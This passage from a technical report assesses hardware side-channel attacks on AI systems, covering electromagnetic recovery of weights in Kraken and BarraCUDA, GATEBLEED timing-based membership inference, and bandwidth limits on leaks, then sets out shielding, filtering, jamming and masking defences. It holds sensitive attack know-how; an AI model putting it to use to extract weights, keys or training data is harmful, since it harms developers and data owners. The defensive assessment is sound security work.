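The size of the improvement is hard to judge. *Kraken* gives the average number of recordings as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts both with the millions BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA also needed only 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights on the same type of computer. Kraken's target was still harder because it used Tensor Cores and its clock ran almost 50% faster.

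The target in the far-field experiment was Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model running inference on an RTX 4090. The antenna was 25 centimetres from the chip in some tests and a metre away, behind glass, in others. At a metre, the researchers made two million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs.

A Tensor Core on this card adds eight products before storing the result. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights and tried to find the last one, which had 5,106 possible values. They did this for one weight in each of three matrices, ranking the possible values by correlation. The correct value came first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

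If the signal carried no information about a weight, the correct value would rank in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts. The three results are therefore good evidence that the weights affect the signal a metre away. But an attacker who always chose the top-ranked value would have got two of the three weights wrong, even knowing the other seven.

Without those seven weights, the attacker would have to guess eight 16-bit numbers together. Holding the other seven inputs constant would reduce the task to about 18 trillion combinations per weight. A user can't do this by choosing the words given to a language model, because the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers that can't be adjusted separately. The researchers say exploiting the far-field signal is not yet practical.

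| Experiment | Chip and model | Sensor | Recordings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano, version of EfficientNet-B0 with 16-bit weights | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, version of EfficientNet-B0 with 8-bit weights | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
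| *Kraken*, near field | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer image network | Above the exposed chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 weights in the first layer |
| *Kraken*, far field | RTX 4090, Llama 3.2 1B | One metre away, behind glass | 2 million | One of three weights ranked first, with seven neighbours known each time |

Coarser facts were much easier to recover with the antenna. Each token Llama generated appeared as a separate pass, so an eavesdropper could count the tokens in an answer. Larger batches also took visibly longer.

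A data-centre GPU would be harder to attack than either Jetson. An H100 has 132 of the processing blocks that contain the Tensor Cores, compared with eight in the Orin Nano, and Horvath and colleagues expect an attacker to need several probes to cover a large GPU. The cooler is also in the way, and removing it from a card as powerful as the RTX 4090 could make the chip overheat and shut down, which would end the recording and alert the owner.

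### Why training is harder to attack

Each weight update in training changes the values the attacker is trying to find, so averaging recordings across steps mixes different values of each weight. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example has only 200 steps, while Kraken's far-field experiment used two million recordings of weights that never changed.

The attacker gets more than one chance to observe each weight per step. With 500,000 tokens in a batch, the chips use each weight about 500,000 times in the forward pass before updating it. But many of these uses happen in parallel, and they may be spread over dozens of chips. The attacker also has to know the inputs to predict how many bits should flip. During training, the inputs are the developer's own data, so someone who has never seen a confidential dataset can't make that prediction.

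Updates don't always change the numbers the chips calculate with. Many training programs keep a precise copy of each weight for the updates and a 16-bit copy for the calculations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012. In fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical step moves the precise copy by 0.00001 or less. The 16-bit copy then takes about 12 steps in the same direction to move by one jump, and longer if the steps partly cancel. An attacker could combine recordings from neighbouring steps, but the recovered weights would be close to those of the original model. If that model is public, the attacker needs only the small changes made by fine-tuning, and combining recordings blurs them.

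Some weights stay fixed for longer:

- **Frozen layers.** In a LoRA run on a secret model, the attacker can collect recordings of the frozen weights throughout, as during inference. If the model is public, those weights are worth nothing to a thief, and the small added matrices that hold the secret change at every step.
- **Saved checkpoints.** Saving a checkpoint sends each bit along a cable only once or a few times, which gives the attacker little to average. Encryption would also make the intercepted data useless without the key. The risk rises if the developer later runs the checkpoint, because the model is then doing inference with fixed weights.
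- **Evaluation runs.** The Llama-2 70B job described earlier paused every 48 steps for evaluation, which uses only forward passes. If the developer tests the model on a public benchmark, the attacker may even know the inputs. But a benchmark with 10,000 questions, run one at a time, gives 10,000 recordings of the prompts, a two-hundredth of the number in Kraken's far-field experiment. The weights then change again before the next evaluation.

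For most secret models, an attacker would do better to wait until training ends. The developer may then run the same weights for months, and if customers can use the model, the attacker can choose some of the inputs.

### The bandwidth limit

Even with a perfect method of analysis, an attacker can't extract information faster than the signal carries it. Claude Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without errors:

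C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the channel's bandwidth in hertz (cycles per second) and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of −30 decibels means that the noise is 1,000 times as powerful as the signal. A channel 10 MHz wide then carries at most

10,000,000 × log₂(1.001) ≈ 14,400 bits per second.

A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.12 × 10¹² bits. At 14,400 bits per second, leaking the weights would take about 2.5 years, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than 0.02 seconds.

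The answer depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio. The table below uses a 10 MHz bandwidth throughout. The adapter, which is the set of matrices that LoRA adds to a model, has 200 million weights in this example.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Highest rate | 70 billion weights | Adapter with 200 million weights | 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 dB | 144 bits/s | 246 years | 257 days | 1.8 seconds |
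| −30 dB | 14,400 bits/s | 2.5 years | 2.6 days | 18 milliseconds |
| −10 dB | 1.4 million bits/s | 9.4 days | 39 minutes | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 0 dB | 10 million bits/s | 31 hours | 5.3 minutes | 0.03 milliseconds |

At 0 dB, where the signal is as strong as the noise, the limit no longer protects the weights of a model that runs unchanged for months. An attacker could also shorten the extraction times by using a wider band or several independent sensors. The attacker may not need all 16 bits of each weight, since many models still work well with 4-bit weights. Extracting 4 bits per weight would take about seven months at −30 dB.

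However, the formula gives an upper limit that assumes the sender encodes the message ideally for the channel. A GPU's emanations aren't encoded this way. They mix the effects of many weights, repeat some information many times and may omit other information entirely. Malicious software that deliberately transmitted the weights could come closer to the limit, but that would be a covert channel rather than a side channel.

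BarraCUDA shows how far real attacks can fall short. It recovered 9,564 parameters of 16 bits each, or about 153,000 bits, from ten days of recording with the probe right beside the chip. That is 0.18 bits per second. The rate is low partly because the researchers had limited computing resources and analysed only two layers.

During training, the attacker also has to extract the weights before the next update changes them. At −30 dB, the side channel can carry at most about 118,000 bits during an 8.2-second training step, enough for about 7,400 of the model's 70 billion weights.

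### Is direct weight theft plausible?

The bandwidth figures support the view that emanations threaten keys and metadata, such as the size and timing of a run, much more than weights. But an attacker who gets the encrypted weights from a stolen disk, a backup or an intercepted transfer needs only the 256-bit key to read them, and might recover that key from emanations. Protecting the weights therefore requires protecting every machine that handles their keys, including ordinary servers that never run the model. The laptop experiments described earlier suggest that such machines may be easier targets than a GPU.

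Horvath and colleagues think that a state could extract a complete network, including its weights, from a small device. But Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University writes that no existing side channel can recover the weights of large language models in a scalable and predictable way. He considers it practically impossible to obtain an exact copy of a large network through side channels. His post, *Spilling the Neural Tea*, appeared in April 2026 on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group.

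These positions are compatible, because one concerns a network with a few million parameters on a device the attacker possesses and the other concerns models with billions. They leave open how well the method would scale for an attacker with long-term access to the hardware and far more computing power than a university. Money would help with the analysis, which divides easily among many computers, but would help less with getting probes onto hundreds of working GPUs unnoticed.

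Rakin argues that a thief can settle for a model that behaves like the original on the inputs that matter. Side channels might then supply coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or how many are zero, and training a copy could fill in the rest. This reduces the amount of information to steal, but not always by enough. The signs alone of 70 billion weights are 70 billion bits, which would take 56 days at 14,400 bits per second. The share of zeros is a single number that would take a fraction of a second, but it reveals much less. Training the copy may also require some of the original training data, which Rakin concedes an attacker may not have.

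Some of the evidence may be secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, lists side channels and emissions among the security problems that a US government AI project would face. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers, but redacted parts of the published text, so outsiders can't assess all the evidence for their conclusions. They also report claims by laboratory insiders that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Even if true, these claims don't show that the weights were recovered from emissions. The insiders described weak security in general, and a spy who can copy a file over the network has no reason to reconstruct it from radio signals.

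On the public evidence, stealing a large model's weights from outside the building looks implausible. Stealing a small part of a model with a probe on the chip is plausible for a well-resourced state. The most attractive target would be the adapter of a fine-tuned public model, because it is small and the thief can download everything else. *Kraken* uses this scenario to motivate its far-field attack, although the three weights it targeted belonged to the original model, not to an adapter.

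### Finding out what a model trained on

Training data could leak in two ways. An attacker might read the examples as the chips process them, or might query a finished model to find out whether a particular text was in its training set. The second attack, called membership inference, works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on than on new ones.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by timing a processor. Recent Intel server processors contain a unit for multiplying matrices, called AMX. To save energy, the processor switches the unit off in stages when no program is using it. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, but up to 20,000 when the unit has to wake from the deepest stage. The attacker runs a small program on the same processor core as the AI model and times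 its own multiplications. If one is fast, the model must have used the unit recently.

The researchers tested this on a 24-layer early-exit transformer, a model that stops partway through its layers once its confidence in an answer is high enough. This one could stop after the twelfth layer. Its confidence was higher on its training examples, so it tended to stop earlier on them and the AMX unit went idle sooner. The attacker submits a text, times a multiplication and infers from the delay whether the text was in the training set.

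The attack was right 81% of the time. It correctly identified 78% of the texts that were in the training set and wrongly flagged 16% of those that were not. These error rates matter most when few of the tested texts were in the training set. If an attacker tests 1,000 documents and only ten were used in training, the attack will flag about eight of the ten and about 158 of the others. Fewer than one in twenty flagged documents would have been used in training. Repeating the test can reduce timing errors, but it won't help with a text that the model handles easily without having trained on it.

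The attacker needs neither special permissions nor access to the model's answers or confidence scores. NC State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, the announcement of the work, says that physical access to the server is also unnecessary. But the attacker must already have the text being tested, get the model to process it and run a program on the right core. Kalyanapu and colleagues also measured a gap of about 500,000 clock cycles between complete runs on the two kinds of text, roughly a quarter of a millisecond at 2 GHz. They argue that someone could detect this gap over a network from the response time alone, but the 81% figure comes from the attack on the shared core.

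These results all come from inference on Intel processors, and the model was tiny by current standards. Large models mostly run on GPUs, and a standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, so it has no early exit to detect. In another test, the attack always identified which of two experts a mixture-of-experts model had used when one expert had at least eight more layers than the other. When the difference was two layers, it was right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Many mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, and this result suggests they would be hard to attack in the same way.

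Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers that blocks the most serious variants. Turning off the AMX unit whenever the processor switches programs would also work, but it would increase power use by 2% to 12%.

### Membership is not the text

A membership test gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a text the attacker already has was in the training set. At GATEBLEED's error rates, each answer provides about 0.3 bits of information on average if half of the tested texts were in the training set. A 1,000-token document takes up to 17,000 bits without compression, assuming a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

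An attacker who can test whether a document was in the training data can't easily recover unknown text by testing many guesses. Suppose someone knows a whole document except for a four-digit number and tests all 10,000 versions. With a false-alarm rate of 16%, about 1,600 wrong versions would pass. The number is probably higher in practice, since a model trained on the real document is likely to be confident about versions that differ by only a few digits.

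Whether a particular document was in the training data can still be sensitive information. If a leaked report is in a government's training set, the leak is probably genuine and the government considered the report useful. A company may face a lawsuit if someone can show that it trained on data without permission.

Reading the training data directly would require recovering the network's inputs during training. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Poster* that an attacker who knows a network's architecture can work out its input from a single side-channel measurement. Needing only one measurement would help greatly in training, where the chips may process each example only once. But recovering one input to a small network is much easier than separating thousands of tokens that a GPU processes together. The antenna used in Kraken could detect whether Llama was processing fixed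 or random inputs from 50,000 recordings, but that test did not reconstruct any text.

The bandwidth limit protects a small dataset less than it protects the weights. The 100 million tokens in the fine-tuning example hold at most 1.7 billion bits, less than 1/600 of the information in the model's weights. During the 27-minute run, an ideal channel at −30 dB could carry about 24 million bits, or roughly 1.4 million tokens. That is only 1.4% of the dataset, but as much text as ten or more books. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the attacker gets several chances to record each example.

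## Shielding, filtering, distance and masking

The estimate that a fine-tuning run could leak 1.4 million tokens was based on a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 decibels. A defender can lower that ratio by weakening the signal or adding noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, Shannon's limit falls in proportion to the ratio, so each further 10-decibel reduction divides the possible leak by ten. An enclosure that weakened the signal by 100 decibels would reduce the limit for the 27-minute run from 24 million bits to about 0.002 bits. Metal walls can block radio frequencies this well, but they do almost nothing to hide the slow cycles in a cluster's power demand, which a defender has to conceal by other means.

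### How a metal enclosure works

Engineers measure shielding effectiveness by comparing the field that a receiver picks up without the enclosure, E₀, with the field it picks up when the enclosure is in place, E₁:

SE = 20 × log₁₀(E₀ / E₁) decibels

At 100 decibels, one part in 100,000 of the field's amplitude gets out.

Electronic Design's *Shielding*, an article for electronics engineers, attributes a shield's attenuation to reflection and absorption. A wave that hits a metal wall drives currents in its surface that reflect most of the wave. The part that enters the metal weakens with depth. The skin depth is the thickness that reduces the amplitude to 37% of its initial value, a loss of about 8.7 decibels. For copper it is roughly 66 millimetres divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz, so a wall absorbs high frequencies far better than low ones.

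| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Absorption by 1 mm of copper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Hz | 66 mm | 0.1 dB |
| 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | 4 dB |
| 100 kHz | 0.21 mm | 42 dB |
| 10 MHz | 0.02 mm | 420 dB |

Steel can also shield AI racks. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation in California, considered enclosing them in cheap sheet steel. MIRI gives the skin depth of mild steel at 800 MHz as about 7 micrometres, so a sheet 1 millimetre thick is about 140 skin depths and would in theory absorb more than 1,000 decibels. Real enclosures fall far short of that because the signal escapes by easier routes than through the metal. MIRI mentions tests in which some enclosures designed to an NSA specification reached 100 decibels between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

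Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through the wall itself. MIRI cites an experiment in which the field behind a centimetre of copper was about equally strong at every frequency below 200 Hz but had vanished by 100 kHz. The once-per-step rhythm of a training run is far below 200 Hz, but the magnetic field it produces weakens quickly with distance, so an observer would have to be close to the wall to use it.

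### Doors, seams and vents

An enclosure shields about as well as its worst opening. If the walls of a room let through one ten-billionth of the power (100 decibels of shielding) and a worn door seal lets through one millionth (60 decibels), the room as a whole provides about 60 decibels, and thicker walls would not improve it.

The US military handbook *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988, partly online at Integrated Publishing) describes doors as the weakest part of a shielded room. They are its largest openings, and daily use damages them. Many rely on rows of springy metal fingers that press against the frame to keep the metal continuous all the way round. Anderson warns in *Side Channels* that seals can also be sabotaged, because the cleaners at an embassy in a hostile country will be on the local secret police's payroll and will loosen the gaskets.

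How much a seam leaks depends more on its length than its width. A slot half a wavelength long, which is 3 centimetres at 5 GHz, lets a wave through almost freely. By a common rule of thumb, a shorter slot of length l attenuates the wave by 20 × log₁₀(λ/2l) decibels, where λ is the wavelength. Even a 3-millimetre slot gives only about 20 decibels of attenuation at 5 GHz, so builders weld the seams of good enclosures or press them together along their whole length.

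LearnEMC's *Shielding* notes that equipment in a badly designed enclosure can radiate more than it would without one. For example, an unfiltered wire through the enclosure wall picks up signals inside and radiates them outside.

### Why waves can't pass through a narrow tube

Chips need cooling, so an enclosure needs holes for air or water. A hole can be safe if it is a metal tube that is narrow and long enough. The electric field along a metal surface has to be practically zero, and a wave that is too long for the tube can't meet this condition on every side and still travel. Fields below a cutoff frequency therefore die away inside the tube. According to Electronic Design, the tube reflects the energy back to the source rather than absorbing it.

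The handbook's formula for the cutoff of a round tube is 6,929 MHz divided by the diameter in inches. A tube 1 centimetre wide measures 0.394 inches, which gives 17.6 GHz. The textbook formula gives the same answer:

f_c = 1.841 × c / (π × D × √ε)

Here c is the speed of light, D is the diameter, and ε describes how much the material in the tube slows a wave. For air, ε is practically 1.

The handbook gives the attenuation of a tube of length L at a frequency f below the cutoff as

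SE = 31.9 × (L/D) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) decibels

A tube 1 centimetre wide and 3 centimetres long attenuates signals by about 96 decibels at low frequencies and 92 at 5 GHz, but provides almost no attenuation above 17.6 GHz. According to *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a military handbook on grounding and shielding, formulas of the kind used here hold for air-filled tubes at least three times as long as they are wide.

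One such tube carries very little air, so builders pack many side by side into a honeycomb panel. *MIL-HDBK-419A* recommends these panels where a metal screen would obstruct the airflow or shield too poorly.

A single copper wire pushed through a honeycomb vent can undo its protection, because a wire inside a metal tube forms a coaxial cable. According to lecture notes from the US Particle Accelerator School (USPAS), coaxial cables carry signals in a pattern called the TEM mode. This mode has no cutoff, so any frequency can pass, down to direct current. Glass fibre doesn't have this effect, provided the cable contains no metal reinforcement.

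Filling a tube with water lowers its cutoff frequency by a factor of about 9, the square root of water's ε of about 80 at these frequencies. The cutoff of a 1-centimetre tube drops from 17.6 GHz to about 2 GHz, and that of a 4-centimetre coolant pipe drops from 4.4 GHz to roughly 0.5 GHz. The US Army encounters this problem when it tests liquid-cooled electronics in shielded rooms. Faust and Aloi, in *Analysis, Modeling, and Measurement of Shielding Effectiveness for a Cylindrical Waveguide*, complain that manufacturers give buyers little information about how well a tube shields once it contains a fluid. They calculated that a honeycomb insert with openings of about 6 millimetres raises the cutoff of a 1-inch tube from 6.9 GHz to at least 29.8 GHz in air. Dividing by nine gives about 3.3 GHz in water.

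Water makes up for some of the loss by absorbing microwaves. At room temperature it attenuates an 800 MHz signal by very roughly 25 decibels per metre and a 3 GHz signal by about 300. A wide coolant pipe therefore leaks most easily at hundreds of megahertz, above its cutoff but below the range that water absorbs well. A honeycomb insert blocks those frequencies, and a metre or so of water can absorb the higher ones. The metal pipe also needs good electrical contact with the wall where it passes through, or it will carry currents out on its surface.

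### What distance is worth

In free space, the amplitude of a wave is inversely proportional to distance, so the signal weakens by 20 decibels each time the distance increases tenfold. The ModelSpy attack worked at up to 6 metres. At 600 metres, 100 times as far, its signal would be 40 decibels weaker, and an eavesdropper would need to improve reception by 40 decibels. In principle, a dish a few metres across could provide this, as could averaging 10,000 perfectly aligned repetitions of the signal.

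Suppose the defender puts the GPU in an enclosure that attenuates its emissions by 100 decibels. At 600 metres, the signal would then be 100 decibels too weak even for the improved receiver. To compensate, the eavesdropper would have to move the receiver 100,000 times closer, to within 6 millimetres of the GPU, which would put it inside the enclosure.

This calculation assumes free space, with no walls, ground or reflections. On a real site, reflections strengthen a signal in some places and weaken it in others, and a signal that travels close to the ground often fades faster than the free-space rule of 20 decibels per factor of ten in distance. The rule also fails in the near field, where a small source's magnetic field falls with the cube of distance. At 1 MHz the near field extends to about 48 metres. The magnetic field weakens by about 54 decibels between 6 and 48 metres and by another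 22 between 48 and 600 metres, for a total of 76 decibels, while the free-space rule gives 40. Using that rule to extrapolate from a low-frequency measurement taken beside a chip therefore overestimates the signal's range.

Governments have used distance as a cheap form of protection through the zone system, which rates equipment by the distance at which it should be safe. In free space, moving the fence from 20 metres to 120 reduces the signal beyond it by 16 decibels, and moving it from 120 metres to 1,200 reduces it by another 20. A Dutch rule for voting machines required emissions 12 decibels below the limit for the 20-metre zone. Twelve decibels corresponds to a factor of four in distance, so the machines had to be safe at 5 metres.

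Anderson writes that zoning greatly cut the cost of protection, because an organisation could keep its most sensitive data on the equipment furthest from the fence and shield only what it had to. An AI developer could do the same by placing the servers that handle encryption keys in the middle of the site. But distance helps only if guards control the ground around the equipment, and it doesn't protect against a receiver that an insider leaves in the next room or signals that leave along a cable.

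### Cables and filters

Cables carry signals much further than the air does. Anderson explains that military installations separate red equipment, which handles secrets in readable form, from black equipment, which may connect to the outside world. Without that separation, a telephone line that runs beside a server's cables can pick up their signals through crosstalk and carry them off the site. Currie (2023), in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres*, considers this a more critical threat than direct radiation, and treats any cable that passes close to red equipment as red itself. Currie is a director of a company that makes filters and so has an interest in this conclusion, but physics supports it, because a wire guides a signal that would spread out and fade in open air.

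Separation is cheap in a new building but takes a lot of work in an old one. Anderson estimates that it can cost millions to filter the hundreds of cables leaving an air base's operations room and to keep red and black apart afterwards. Installers also make mistakes. Leaked documents about US Coast Guard ships listed wrong cable types, incorrect grounding, missing filters and cables too close together.

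Optical fibre avoids much of this because it neither radiates at radio frequencies nor picks up signals from nearby cables, and it can leave an enclosure through a narrow tube without a filter. Someone who taps the fibre can still observe the volume and timing of the traffic. Harris and Harris report that former cyber operators regard even private fibre between data centres as highly vulnerable to states.

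Power has to arrive through metal conductors, which need a low-pass filter that passes the mains frequency and blocks everything well above it. Currie gives the usual benchmarks as 100 decibels of attenuation from 10 kHz to 10 GHz for a building's mains supply and 60 decibels from 100 kHz to 1 GHz for a single piece of equipment. Ordinary commercial filters stop working properly far below the top of these ranges. Better filters waste some power, leak some current to earth and take up space, and their capacitors can fail.

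A good mains filter should remove the ripple that Sen Gupta and colleagues used to monitor servers, because it comes from circuits that switch tens of thousands of times a second. The current signals that Gargiulo and Kulp used to recognise training are harder to remove, because most of them lie below about 20 kHz. A filter that starts at 10 kHz misses much of that range, and one that starts at 100 kHz misses all of it. Server power supplies smooth out some of these signals before they reach the mains, but Gargiulo and Kulp measured at the GPU, so their results don't show how much would get through.

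MIRI calculated how much data a spy could deliberately send at frequencies too low for the filter to block. A power cable with a 10 kHz passband could carry 10,000 bits a second if the signal were as strong as the noise, and about 67,000 if it were 100 times as strong. A block of eight racks with 64 cables could carry up to 4.3 million bits a second. These rates would require a hidden transmitter, and accidental leakage would be far smaller. MIRI proposes protecting the cable by adding noise that only the defender can predict and subtract.

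### Hiding the power rhythm

No filter can remove the rhythm of the training steps from the mains, because the rhythm is part of the power the cluster consumes. When the load rises and falls every 8.2 seconds (0.12 Hz), the amplitude of the 60 Hz current rises and falls with it, which adds two small components to the spectrum at 59.88 and 60.12 Hz. A filter sharp enough to block them would interfere with the supply itself. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary software sent 1,000 bits a second along a power line by varying a processor's power consumption.

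The defender therefore has to make the demand steadier. Batteries and capacitors can fill the dip at the end of each step. In the earlier example of a 20-megawatt dip that lasts half a second, they deliver or absorb 10 megajoules per step. If they lose a tenth of the energy passing through them, they waste 1 megajoule per step. Dummy work (pointless calculations that keep the chips busy) would use the full 10.

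Filling dips as deep and long as those in the earlier example of 100,000 H100s with dummy work takes a lot of power. Each chip draws 700 watts for 80% of the cycle and 100 watts for the rest, or 580 on average. Keeping it at 700 throughout adds 120 watts, an increase of 21%, or 12 megawatts for the whole cluster. Holding the chip at a floor of 400 watts between bursts would add half as much power but leave half of the swing, and an observer could compensate by averaging over four times as many steps.

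Long runs make this problem severe. A 60-day run with 8.2-second steps has about 632,000 steps, and averaging that many perfectly aligned steps makes a repeating pattern about 800 times clearer against random noise. Smoothing would have to shrink the ripple 800-fold to cancel that advantage. Step timing drifts in real runs, so an observer would gain less. Still, equipment that cuts the swing to a tenth of its size may satisfy a grid operator but may not stop an observer who can average over a long run.

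A battery at the substation smooths demand only on the grid side, so a tenant or a hidden sensor inside the building can still record the full fluctuations in power draw. Batteries in each rack protect more of the wiring. Dummy work smooths demand at the chip itself, but pointless multiplications may produce a different fast ripple from real ones, so someone with a probe on the GPU's power supply might be able to distinguish them.

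### Why averaging defeats weak noise

Defenders can also add noise to the radio signal. Random noise means an observer has to record for longer, because averaging n recordings of the same pattern improves the signal-to-noise ratio n-fold. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times as powerful, the observer needs 100 times as many recordings. An observer who could have identified a feature of the architecture after 200 steps would then need 20,000, and the 60-day run has more than 30 times that many.

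During training, the same jammer protects the data and the weights much better, because they change between steps and the observer can't average out the noise. The weights stay fixed during inference, so noise again only delays their recovery.

Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming as a defence against ModelSpy, based on their test with a Wi-Fi router. The router reduced ModelSpy's accuracy noticeably from one metre away but only slightly from two, where its signal would be about a quarter as powerful. A useful jammer therefore has to be much stronger or closer than an ordinary router. The researchers also warn that jamming could disrupt Wi-Fi, because the GPU's signal covers the whole range from 5 to 6 GHz.

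An enclosure largely solves that problem by keeping the jammer's signal inside. MIRI proposes placing jammers inside the metal walls, along with a receiver that subtracts the known jamming signal, so that the defender can listen for hidden transmitters while everyone else receives noise. MIRI cites a demonstration with ordinary radios in which this subtraction reduced the noise by 39 decibels. To limit a 1 GHz channel to 1,000 bits a second, the defender needs a signal-to-noise ratio below about −62 decibels, which can be reached by combining shielding and jamming.

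A jammer has to be unpredictable. If it repeats the same sequence, the observer can learn the sequence and subtract it too.

### Masking the computation

Software can make the signals less informative without metal shielding. Anderson and Kuhn's Soft Tempest removed the sharpest edges from the letters on old computer screens. Readers hardly noticed the change, but it eliminated most of the readable radio signal, an improvement worth about one zone. It worked because the signal that revealed the text was concentrated in a part of the spectrum that readers didn't need. Training a network on a GPU has no equivalent part that can be removed, so masking generally requires extra work.

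**Dummy networks.** Xiao and colleagues propose running dummy networks on the GPU alongside the real one, and cite earlier work in which this curbed an electromagnetic attack. They say it could greatly lengthen inference but did not measure the slowdown. If the dummy network took half of the GPU's time, the real one would take twice as long. The dummy load should also change unpredictably, because Kim and colleagues' timing attack on training lost much more accuracy when the number of other programs on the GPU varied than when it was fixed.

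**Shuffled operations.** If a chip does 64 multiplications in a random order each time, an attacker doesn't know when the one they want to measure takes place. At any moment, the signal from that multiplication is present in only one recording out of 64, which reduces the correlation to a 64th. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of that reduction, by a factor of 4,096. An attack on 8-bit weights that took 300,000 recordings would take 1.2 billion, or about 600 days at the two million a day that Horvath and colleagues managed on the Jetson Nano. But an attacker who adds up the signal over all 64 moments needs only 64 times as many recordings as without shuffling, which takes about ten days. Shuffling also slightly changes the rounding of the sums, so two runs no longer give exactly the same result.

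**Splitting the weights** is what cryptographers call masking in the narrow sense. To multiply an input x by a weight w, the chip picks a random number r and computes r × x and (w − r) × x separately, so that neither multiplication uses w itself. It also has to keep the later steps masked, or the weight's influence reappears when the chip combines the two results. An attacker can still combine measurements of both multiplications, but in a noisy signal this takes far more recordings. Splitting at least doubles the number of multiplications and reduces precision. In bfloat16, rounding a number 100 times as large as the weight can introduce an error of almost 40% of the weight. Encryption keys don't have this problem because they consist of whole numbers. Splitting the weights also leaves the order and size of the layers visible.

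**Constant-time execution.** A program runs in constant time if its duration does not depend on secrets. This would defeat GATEBLEED, which exploited a model that stopped early on familiar texts. If half of all texts exit that 24-layer model after layer 12, the average is 18 layers, so running all 24 every time takes a third more work. Kalyanapu and colleagues' fix of turning off Intel's matrix unit between programs adds less overhead, using 2% to 12% more power. A constant-time program's power use can still vary. Anderson points out that even if a timer makes every encryption last equally long, an attacker can still detect a cache miss (a request for data that isn't in the processor's fast memory) from the power it takes.

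**Padded traffic.** Extra bytes can hide a model's size from someone measuring network traffic. To make the 35-billion-parameter model in the earlier example look like the 70-billion-parameter one, each server has to send 122 gigabytes of dummy data per step. A server with eight 400-gigabit network ports, as is common for H100s, can send this in 0.3 seconds, or 4% of the step. Disguising a LoRA run as full fine-tuning would multiply its traffic about 350-fold but take only about 0.6 seconds per step. Padding is one of the cheaper measures because it uses idle links. However, an observer can still see the rhythm of the bursts unless the servers transmit all the time.

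None of these measures removes the training step, during which thousands of chips wait for each other, so a developer who masks the layers perfectly may still reveal when the run started and how long each step takes.

### Building protection in or adding it later

Harris and Harris write that operators won't be able to retrofit existing data centres to meet appropriate TEMPEST standards. They argue that designers have to plan many defences, such as the distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment, before construction. Elsewhere in the report they say only that retrofitting to the highest security level is "probably" impossible. Several specialists they interviewed also expected that level to require new buildings. The published text contains no measurements or engineering calculations to support this, though the redacted passages might.

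MIRI is more optimistic about blocks of eight racks. Its study concerns AI treaties, under which a data centre's owner might try to smuggle data past inspectors, so it assumes an opponent who hides transmitters in the equipment. The design puts a sheet-steel enclosure with doors around the racks and runs cables, air and water through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Filters clean the power lines. Air gaps and soft mounts stop vibrations from passing between the racks and the building. The coolant falls through open air into a tank, which interrupts the sound and electrical signals that a continuous column of water would carry. Where fibre leaves the enclosure, equipment that the defender controls can receive each signal and retransmit it, so that nobody can hide a second message in the light.

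MIRI estimates that components would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per block, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The raw steel sheets account for under $450 of this. The filters will probably cost the most, but MIRI found their price hard to determine. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. It is a work in progress based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI expects that the parties to a treaty would first want to build one and attack it.

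The disagreement is partly about the goal. MIRI accepts a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only a twentieth of a second. MIRI also leaves out slow magnetic and thermal signals because they carry so little information, although they carry enough to reveal that a training run is under way. Its design therefore suits a defender who worries about the weights, but a site that has to protect keys or classified text needs something stricter. MIRI concedes that 100 decibels of shielding would be complicated to achieve around AI racks because of their airflow, power cables and many optical links, which partly supports Harris and Harris.

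Their claim that retrofitting is impossible still looks too strong. The US Army Corps of Engineers wrote its pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990) for upgrades and retrofits as well as new buildings. Suppliers also sell filters for whole buildings, and the largest that Currie mentions carries 4,800 amperes.

Whether shielding and filtering are practical probably depends mainly on the size of the training run. If that filter carries 4,800 amperes in each phase of a 400-volt supply, it passes about 3.3 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would need around 30 of them, plus shielded walls, doors and vents for entire halls. The operator would also have to stop training for months to install them. The fine-tuning run on 64 GPUs needs only eight servers, which draw about 80 kilowatts, or 115 amperes per phase. Cooling them with air that warms by 15 degrees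 takes 4.4 cubic metres a second, which can pass through about 2 square metres of honeycomb. An operator could put those servers in a shielded room inside an existing building and leave the rest of the data centre as it is.

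## Fine-tuning a model on classified nuclear data

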